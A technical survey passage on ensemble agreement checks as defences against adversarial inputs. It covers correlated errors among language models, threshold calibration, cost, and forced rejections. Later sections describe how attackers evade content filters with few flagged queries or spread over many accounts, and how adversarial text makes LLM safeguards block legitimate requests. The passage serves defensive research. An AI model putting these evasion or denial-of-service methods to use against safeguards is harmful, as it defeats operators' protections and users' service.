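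The mean can also fall without weaknesses becoming shared. If one input breaks seven of eight models and nothing breaks the eighth, the request counts as needing eight inputs. If further training makes the eighth model breakable by a different input, the count drops to two, even though the eighth still shares no weakness with the others. The majority rows, which are less sensitive to a single hard-to-break model, fell too. In a separate pool of ten small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0% while the average robustness of the individual models fell by 5.3%, so weaker members probably don't explain the whole decline. However, each comparison is between the same pool before and after training, so it cannot separate the effect of having one teacher from the effect of further training of any kind. Separating them would require a pool in which each model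 had a different teacher.

### Mistakes that models share without an attack

Models also make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. An attacker who finds a question that every model in the pool gets wrong in the same way can use it unaltered. Shared mistakes may also be a sign of shared weaknesses under attack, but none of the studies of ordinary errors below tested this.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 exam questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, where random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the rate for 349 models was 42.3%, against 12.7% by chance. Part of the excess must come from some wrong options being more plausible than others. This still weakens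 the defence, because a wrong option that every model picks passes the agreement check.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a benchmark in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows how shared errors weaken a unanimity rule. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 290 of those, so a unanimous answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the models had erred independently, that figure would have been about 0.01%. On another 22 items all nine were wrong but did not all give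 the same answer, so a unanimity rule would have rejected these. A third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the "wrong" answers are defensible.

Kohli also converts the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

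Correlations between pairs can still understate how often a whole pool fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model was wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. Chen attributes the gap to questions that every model gets wrong. If 5% of questions are of this kind and each model errs independently on 10% of the rest, two models are both wrong on 5.95% of all questions and five models are all wrong on 5.001%, so adding three models reduces shared errors by less than one percentage point.

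The question format also affects how often all the models fail together. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Chen found that at least one model was right on each of 130 when they were multiple choice, but every model was wrong on 10 of 79 when the options were removed. Models that write their own answers can be wrong in different ways, so 10 is an upper limit on the number of questions where they all gave the same wrong answer.

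### Programs written by coding agents

Multiversion programming, the software method behind the speech-recogniser check, has the same problem. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program independently and found that the programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

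One experiment reused an earlier specification for a program that decides from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Combinations of five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages produced 69 attempts, 48 of which passed a screening test of 200 cases. Those 48 programs were then run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

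Using different tools reduced shared failures only a little. Among faulty programs, 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%). Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification refers to the smallest circle that contains three points, but the programs computed the circle that passes through all three. These circles differ when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, because the smallest circle then has the longest side as its diameter and the third point lies inside it.

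Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that redundancy is useful. They tested majority voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed.

Much of this success came from the 27 of the 48 programs that never failed. Any group with at least two of them always has a correct majority, which accounts for 10,296 of the 11,844 perfect groups. The other 5,452 groups failed an average of about 416 times, and none failed more than 419 times. Voting therefore removed the faults found in only one program, including those of the worst program, which had failed 10,469 times, but it left almost all the failures caused by the shared mistake. Requiring all three programs to agree would catch that mistake in a group with one correct program, though not in a group whose members all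 share it.

### Choosing members from different developers

These results give some support to choosing members from different developers, but the benefit is small. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the four-option questions, the rate of matching errors for two models of average accuracy is 2.2 percentage points higher if they come from the same company. The rate rises by 13.5 points if both models are instead one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second set of questions, sharing a company had the larger effect, at 6.6 points compared with 5.0 for accuracy. A designer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore gain less diversity than expected.

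Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may do little for safety. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. Both models then accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this joint rate to 8.2%, while reducing each model's own rate to 15% with ρ still at 0.36 lowers it to 6.8%.

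Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations between pairs of models in a set of 15 open models, using simple classifiers that infer each model's verdict from its internal activations. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second type of classifier, the correlation was again lower across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was slightly higher, at 8.9% across families and 8.4% within them.

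Models from different developers can also share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Someone else can create such a connection after a model's release by training it further on another model's outputs (distillation). A designer should therefore ask which data and teacher models were used to train each exact version, and should count how often the candidate models give the same wrong answer to the same input, including inputs made by attacking them jointly.

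Where that history is secret, the models' outputs can still reveal some of it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' answers compress together. If C(x) is the compressed length of answer x, and xy is the two answers joined, the distance is

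(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

Two answers that share much of their structure take up little more space when compressed together than one does alone, so the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou then subtracted the part of this distance that the answers' lengths and mix of characters would explain.

On ten unrelated benchmarks, groups of five models chosen using this result gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority vote, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar ability. When all five models had to agree, the figures were 1.4 and 1.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

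## Choosing the threshold and counting the cost

After choosing the models, a designer must decide how much agreement to require. Requiring more agreement stops more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that this trade-off between robustness and clean performance exists whatever method is used to choose which inputs to reject.

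### Setting the threshold on clean inputs

Designers rarely know what future attacks will look like, but they do have clean inputs. The usual recipe is to fix a tolerable false rejection rate α, score a set of clean inputs that played no part in training, and place the threshold so that a share α of them falls on the wrong side. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) writes this as

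τ = the (1 − α)-quantile of the clean scores,

and rejects an input if its score is above τ. The score in that paper counts how many attack-related internal features an image activates, but the recipe works for any score, including the distance between two members' outputs. With α = 2% and 1,000 clean inputs, τ lies just below the 20th-highest score.

The rate on new inputs will differ somewhat from the rate on the validation set. If 20 of 1,000 validation inputs exceed the threshold, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.1% to 2.9%. In *Learning to Verify* (2026), a detector calibrated to reject about 5% of clean images rejected between 5.13% and 5.55%. The difference is much larger if the inputs change. For example, a little harmless noise made the ensemble of Bagnall and colleagues reject about a third of its images.

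Votes come in whole numbers, so a voting rule offers only a few false rejection rates to choose from. Adding up ranks or comparing probabilities gives finer steps between rates.

After fixing the threshold, the designer measures the attack success rate, using attacks built to get past it. *Learning to Verify* collects 1,000 targeted adversarial examples for each evaluation, 100 per target class, from attacks designed with knowledge of the detector, and counts how many the detector accepts. *VoteAlign* (2026), a detector designed for few false rejections, had an easier test, because the attacks were designed only to fool the classifier and the detector scored the finished images. Its results therefore describe an attacker who does not know that the detector exists. If the designer later changes the threshold, the attacks have to be run again, because an adaptive attack stops as soon as it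 reaches the agreement that the old threshold required.

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks detected at a false rejection rate of 1%, because overall accuracy doesn't distinguish missed attacks from rejected clean images. On equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a detector that catches a fifth of the attacks and rejects no clean images is 60% accurate, and so is one that catches every attack but rejects four fifths of the clean images.

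Another approach is to assign penalties to wrong answers and rejections. In *ATRO* (2020), the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection. An answer with probability p of being wrong has an average penalty of p, so the system should reject when p is greater than c. With two classes, the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so there is no reason to reject if c is ½ or more. If c is 0, the system may as well reject everything. The δ measure used for BUZz also combines the two kinds of loss but gives them equal weight, which suits few applications. For medical scans, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) advises choosing the threshold separately for each model and medical problem, according to whether missed attacks or false alarms matter more.

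### Five members, each right 95% of the time

Suppose five members each answer 95% of clean inputs correctly, and their errors are independent. All five are right on 0.95⁵ = 77.4% of inputs. Exactly four are right on another 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 = 20.4%, so a rule that requires four votes gives the right answer 97.7% of the time. Now suppose an attack fools each member independently with probability 0.3, always into the same wrong class. It fools all five with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%, and at least four with probability 0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 ≈ 3.1%.

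| Votes required | Right answer on a clean input | Wrong answer on an attacked input | Attacked input rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 77.4% | 0.24% | 83% |
| Four | 97.7% | 3.1% | 44% |
| Three | 99.9% | 16.3% | 0% |

Requiring four votes instead of five raises clean accuracy by 20 points but makes the attack about 13 times as likely to succeed. A designer who tolerates a false rejection rate of at most 2% would have to require only three votes, because the four-vote rule rejects 2.3% of clean inputs.

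Real members do not err independently. A simple model gives all five the same outcome with probability ρ and independent outcomes otherwise, which makes ρ the correlation between any two members. A value of ρ = 0.4 is about what Kohli measured for the ordinary errors of nine language models. At that value, clean accuracy under unanimity rises from 77.4% to 84.4%, because the members' mistakes overlap and so affect fewer inputs in total. The attack success rate rises from 0.24% to 12.1%, because an attack that fools one member now tends to fool the rest. With four votes required, clean accuracy falls slightly, to 96.6%, and attack success rises to 13.8%.

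The false rejection rate is a misleading way to compare ensembles under a unanimity rule, because the ensemble that rejects the fewest clean inputs may be the one whose members are most alike.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the chance of a wrong majority vote falls exponentially as models are added, provided the attack fools each model independently and less than half the time. The paper also has a version of this result for weakly correlated models.

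The attack figures in the table do not apply to a joint attack, because the individual rates of 0.3 do not determine whether some input within the limit fools enough members at once, or whether a search will find it. The clean accuracies still hold, since nobody is searching for clean inputs that make the members disagree.

### A statistical test on the top two vote counts

Liang and Samavi replaced the fixed threshold with a test of whether the leading class is clearly ahead. In *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2021), they trained 50 networks of the same design and added random noise to each input before the networks voted. Let n_A and n_B be the vote counts of the top two classes, and n their sum. The test asks how often n fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly. For n_A > n_B, the usual two-sided version gives

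p = 2 · Σ_{j ≥ n_A} C(n, j) / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes out of n. The system answers if p is below 0.05 and otherwise rejects the input.

If all 50 votes go to two classes, a split of 33 to 17 passes (p = 0.033) and one of 32 to 18 fails (p = 0.065). The test counts only votes for the top two classes, so the winner may need far less than a majority. With ten classes, 14 votes are enough if each of the other nine classes gets four (p = 0.031). An ensemble of five would reject every input at this level, because even a unanimous vote gives p = 2/32 = 0.0625. Six unanimous votes are enough to pass.

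The 5% level limits how often the test would declare a winner between two classes that are really tied. This limit holds only if the votes are independent, and the CIFAR-10 networks' votes were not independent because the networks shared a design and training data. The level is also not a false rejection rate, so a designer who uses the test still needs clean validation data to measure how many good inputs it rejects.

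In their hardest experiment, Liang and Samavi attacked three of the networks separately, added the three alterations together and applied the sum to MNIST digits. The plain vote of 50 networks was right on 22.2% of the attacked digits. Noise raised this to 72.2%, and the test raised it to 83.5%. The 83.5% seems to count only the digits that the system answered, because it matches 101 right answers out of 121, and the experiment had 180 attacked digits. If so, the test cut the attack success rate from 27.8% to 11.1%, but it also cut the share of all attacked digits answered correctly from 72.2% to 56.1%. An adaptive attacker would search for an input that wins the vote clearly, and none of these attacks did that.

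### When attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, a false rejection rate of only 2% can mean that most rejected inputs are clean. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks. It wrongly rejects 2% of the other 999,900, or about 20,000. Even if it also rejects every attack, only about one rejection in 201 is an attack. A person who spent one minute on each rejected input would need more than 330 hours to check them all.

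For half of the rejections to be attacks, the false rejection rate would have to be 0.01%. The best version of MVP-EARS, the check that compares speech recognisers, had a measured rate of 0.04%, which would mean four false rejections for every attack. Such low rates are also hard to verify. A designer who sees no rejections among 30,000 clean inputs can be only about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01%.

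Test sets hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. Half of the recordings used to test MVP-EARS were attacks. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) used network traffic records, 18.2% of which were attacks even before adversarial ones were added. If a system caught every attack and had a false rejection rate of 2%, 92% of its rejections would be correct when 18.2% of inputs were attacks. That share would fall to 0.5% with 100 attacks in a million inputs.

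### Computing time, memory and delay

Five members of the same size need five times the computation of one, and five times the memory if they all stay loaded. Running them in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the work. Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, model the cost of k similar members as

c₀ · k^(1−ρ),

where c₀ is the cost of one member and ρ now measures how far they run in parallel, from 0 (one after another) to 1 (all at once). Five members cost 5c₀ at ρ = 0, about 2.2c₀ at ρ = 0.5 and c₀ at ρ = 1. The last figure makes sense for delay but not for electricity or hardware.

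Even when the models run in parallel, the system has to wait for the slowest one, so it is slow more often than a single model. Suppose each model independently takes 100 milliseconds on 90% of inputs and 300 milliseconds on the other 10%. A system that requires five such models to agree unanimously then takes 300 milliseconds on 41% of inputs.

Running the members in sequence allows the system to stop once the outcome is certain. If three of five votes are enough and the first three members agree, the other two do not need to run. With five members that are each 95% accurate, make errors independently and never give the same wrong answer, the average number of runs per clean input is 3.2 for a three-vote rule, 4.2 for a four-vote rule and 4.6 for unanimity. Unanimity saves the fewest runs because it can stop early only when it rejects an input.

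Larger savings come from members of different sizes. Kolawole and colleagues run a few small models first and pass the input to a larger one only if too few of the small ones agree. They estimate the voting threshold on a small set of unseen data, aiming for a limit on how often the small models agree on a wrong answer. If γ is the cost of a small model relative to the large one, and q the share of inputs passed on, the average cost relative to always using the large model is

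k^(1−ρ) · γ + q.

The paper's proposition prints k^ρ, but its definition of the ensemble's cost gives k^(1−ρ). Its ImageNet example compares a model that is 63% accurate and needs about 1 billion operations with one that is 83% accurate and needs 70 billion, so γ is 1/70. Running three small models in sequence then adds 3/70, or about 4%, of the large model's cost. If they settle 70% of the inputs, the average cost is 34% of the large model's. When each small model costs at least a fifth as much as the large one, the method needs some parallelism to save anything. In the worst case, where all the models are the same size and run one after another, and every input is passed on, the method costs k + 1 times as much as the large model alone.

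Kolawole and colleagues found that their cascades were usually one or two points more accurate than the best single model at the same number of operations. That comparison assumes ρ = 1, so it counts the operations of several small models as those of one. In a test using 2024 rental prices for graphics processors, the cascades cut the cost of image tasks to a third or less and the cost of language tasks by 10% to 30%.

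These results are for ordinary inputs. The paper acknowledges that slightly altered inputs can produce confident mistakes but argues that such inputs are rare in many settings. That rarity doesn't protect against someone who makes them on purpose. An attacker needs to fool only the small models, because the large model never runs once they agree. An attacker who wants to raise the cost of running the system can instead submit inputs on which the small models disagree, so that the large model has to run.

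### One larger model instead

A designer with the resources for five members could instead use one model five times the size. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison of this kind on CIFAR-10. They trained a pair of networks with averaged outputs and a single wider network with roughly as many parameters as the pair. They then attacked each system with 500 steps of PGD, changing no pixel value by more than 8 intensity levels.

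| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One network, adversarially trained | 84% | 44% |
| One wider network, adversarially trained | 85% | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | not given | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained as one system | 87% | 52% |
| Two networks, ordinary training | 95% | 2% |

The pair beat the wider network when its members were trained against attacks on both at once, but did no better when each was adversarially trained separately. Doubling the ensemble to four members barely improved robustness to a 20-step attack.

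An agreement check could not use that jointly trained ensemble. Grefenstette and colleagues tested the four members of their best system individually and found clean accuracies of 63.8%, 79.1%, 69.1% and 49.0%, although the average of the members' outputs was right 87.6% of the time. The members had learned to compensate for one another's errors. If all four members had to agree, the system would give the right answer on at most 49.0% of clean images.

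Newer work on models that take both pictures and text suggests that the strength of the individual parts matters more than their number. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gave such models several vision encoders, the networks that turn a picture into numbers the language model can use. The least robust encoder limited the robustness of the whole model, even when the others were strong. Under a unanimity rule, by contrast, a single member that resists the attack is enough to block a wrong answer.

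The extra computation can also be used to let one model work longer on each input. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that answer questions about pictures. For a model lightly adversarially trained against changes of up to 2 steps in pixel values, longer computation helped against attacks limited to 16 steps but brought little benefit at 64. Like using several models, longer computation seems to help mainly when training has already provided some robustness.

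None of these comparisons includes a system that rejects inputs when its members disagree. The closest is the BUZz experiment on CIFAR-10, in which one ordinary network with a high confidence threshold did about as well as eight transformed networks and used a small fraction of the computation.

### Forcing a rejection

Some attackers only want to deny service. Under a unanimity rule, they can do this by changing one model's vote, so an ordinary attack on the least robust model is enough, even if the other models are secret. If one of the five models is public, anyone can download it and compute such an attack.

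The harm from a rejection depends on what happens next. A photo service can ask the user for another photo, but a car has no such option when it rejects an image of a road sign. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) lists both missing and late outputs among the failures that can cause an accident.

Most published attack success rates for systems that reject inputs count a forced rejection as a success for the defence. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) counts it as a loss, with a penalty that the designer chooses. The penalty can be high for a barely changed input, which a good system should answer, and low for a heavily changed one.

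*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated the attack on language-model safeguards, which block requests they classify as harmful. It made safeguards block legitimate requests either by adding adversarial text to users' prompts or by corrupting the data used to fine-tune the safeguard. Users can find and remove the added text by checking their software's settings, but only if they suspect something is wrong. A system that blocks a request whenever any of several safeguards flags it would be easier to disrupt this way than one with a single safeguard.

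### What a rejection tells an attacker

An attacker who can query a system learns from every answer, including ⊥. The attacker can find both edges of a buffer zone by trying points along a line that crosses it, and the distance between the edges shows how much protection the rule gives in that direction. The attacker can repeat this in other directions to look for one where the wrong answer begins closer to the original input.

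Attacks of this kind, called decision-based, now need far fewer queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, report that the first such attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small alterations reliably. In their tests on an ImageNet classifier, the best attack needed a median of 328 queries to find an alteration within 8 brightness steps.

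They argue that the number of queries is the wrong thing to count, because a user may lose their account if a content filter catches them uploading forbidden pictures. An attack on such a filter should therefore avoid being flagged. In existing attacks, at least half of the queries were flagged, meaning they got the label the attack was trying to escape. The 328-query attack had 244 queries flagged.

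An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. To find a boundary among 1,000 positions on a line, a binary search takes about ten queries, of which around half are flagged. Starting on the safe side and moving one position at a time may take nearly 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. If two flagged queries are allowed, 45 queries are enough. With such methods, Debenedetti and colleagues cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but their stealthiest attack under an L2 limit needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries as before. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends the idea to any relative weighting of flagged and unflagged queries, and reports a lower weighted total than the earlier stealthy attacks.

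The operator of an agreement check can avoid much of the base-rate problem by counting how often each user's queries return ⊥. A single rejection is almost never caused by an attack. At a 2% false rejection rate, an honest user should see about two rejections in 100 queries, and if the rejections are independent, fewer than one honest user in 100,000 would see more than ten. An attacker searching along the edge of a buffer zone might see 50 in the same number of queries. However, an operator relying on the count would wrongly accuse a user whose camera is noisy, and an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. Counting also does nothing against attacks that need no queries, such as the transfer attacks on BUZz that worked better without queries.

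### Traffic signs, network traffic and program code

Three applied studies from 2025 and 2026 tested ensembles on tasks where a wrong answer could cause harm. None of the ensembles rejects an input when its members disagree.

Gao and colleagues combined three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, to read German traffic signs. Their formula for majority voting gives no output if all three networks differ, but in the experiments the system used AlexNet's answer in that case. The system therefore always gave an answer, and on the hardest images it relied on its least accurate member. The attacks were the one-step fast gradient sign method and ten-step PGD, both with perturbations limited to 0.03 of the full pixel range.

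| System | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | PGD | Dangerous errors under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 92.95% | 46.90% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.34% | 96.50% | 56.77% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | 97.32% | 55.47% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.89% | 97.66% | 61.74% | 338 |
| Weighted average | 98.35% | 98.15% | 62.20% | 48 |

The last column counts mistakes that could cause a serious accident, such as reading a limit of 30 as 80. The majority vote made fewer errors than any single network but more dangerous ones than VGG16 or EfficientNetB0, possibly because of the fallback to AlexNet. The weighted average gives the safest network the most influence and cut the dangerous errors to 48 without improving accuracy much. Gao and colleagues describe the combined system as markedly more robust, but it still misreads nearly two images in five, which is not safe, and neither attack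 was designed to fool the vote. A small change to the experiment, giving no answer when all three networks differ, might have removed some of the 338 dangerous errors.

Alatawi tested 15 models that classify records of network traffic as normal or as attacks. The study used eight methods to alter attack records to fool one neural network, then tested the other models on the same altered records. On average, 56% passed as normal traffic, according to the paper's results section (its abstract says 41%). Ensembles of nine of the models that did best on clean data were not much better. The altered records got past a majority vote 60% of the time and past averaged probabilities 55% of the time. Records altered with PGD got past the vote about 98% of the time, as one would expect if the members share weaknesses.

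A different ensemble reduced the average success rate to 3%. Alatawi trained it on altered records and gave it a third label, "adversarial", alongside "normal" and "attack". That label serves as a rejection, but the ensemble learns from examples when to use it and does not measure agreement. The training examples came from the same eight methods as the test, so the 3% is weak evidence of how the ensemble would perform against a new method or an attacker who targets it. The alterations changed the numbers that describe the traffic, not the traffic itself, and some of them may be impossible to produce on a real network.

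The code-scanning study is *NATGVD* (Rath, Qi and colleagues, 2025). Its attack rewrites a vulnerable function without changing what the function does, for instance by turning a "while" loop into a "for" loop or reversing a condition and swapping the two branches. Ten programmers and researchers shown examples found the rewritten code natural. The defence was a majority vote among three vulnerability detectors, Devign, ReVeal and ReGVD. With three detectors and two possible verdicts there is always a majority, so the system never rejects an input.

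Of 13,870 rewritten functions that had each evaded at least one detector, 16.88% also evaded the vote. Rath and colleagues compare this with evasion rates of 33.33%, 53.04% and 36.02% for the detectors alone. The comparison is rough because the single-detector rates probably come from the main experiment rather than these functions. The vote also raised 55.9% more false alarms than ReGVD alone, which they consider potentially unacceptable in practice because programmers have to check each one.

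For a scanner with two verdicts, the designer can also require unanimity only for "safe", so that any one detector can raise an alarm. An attacker would then have to fool all three detectors with the same function, but programmers would receive every false alarm from each detector.
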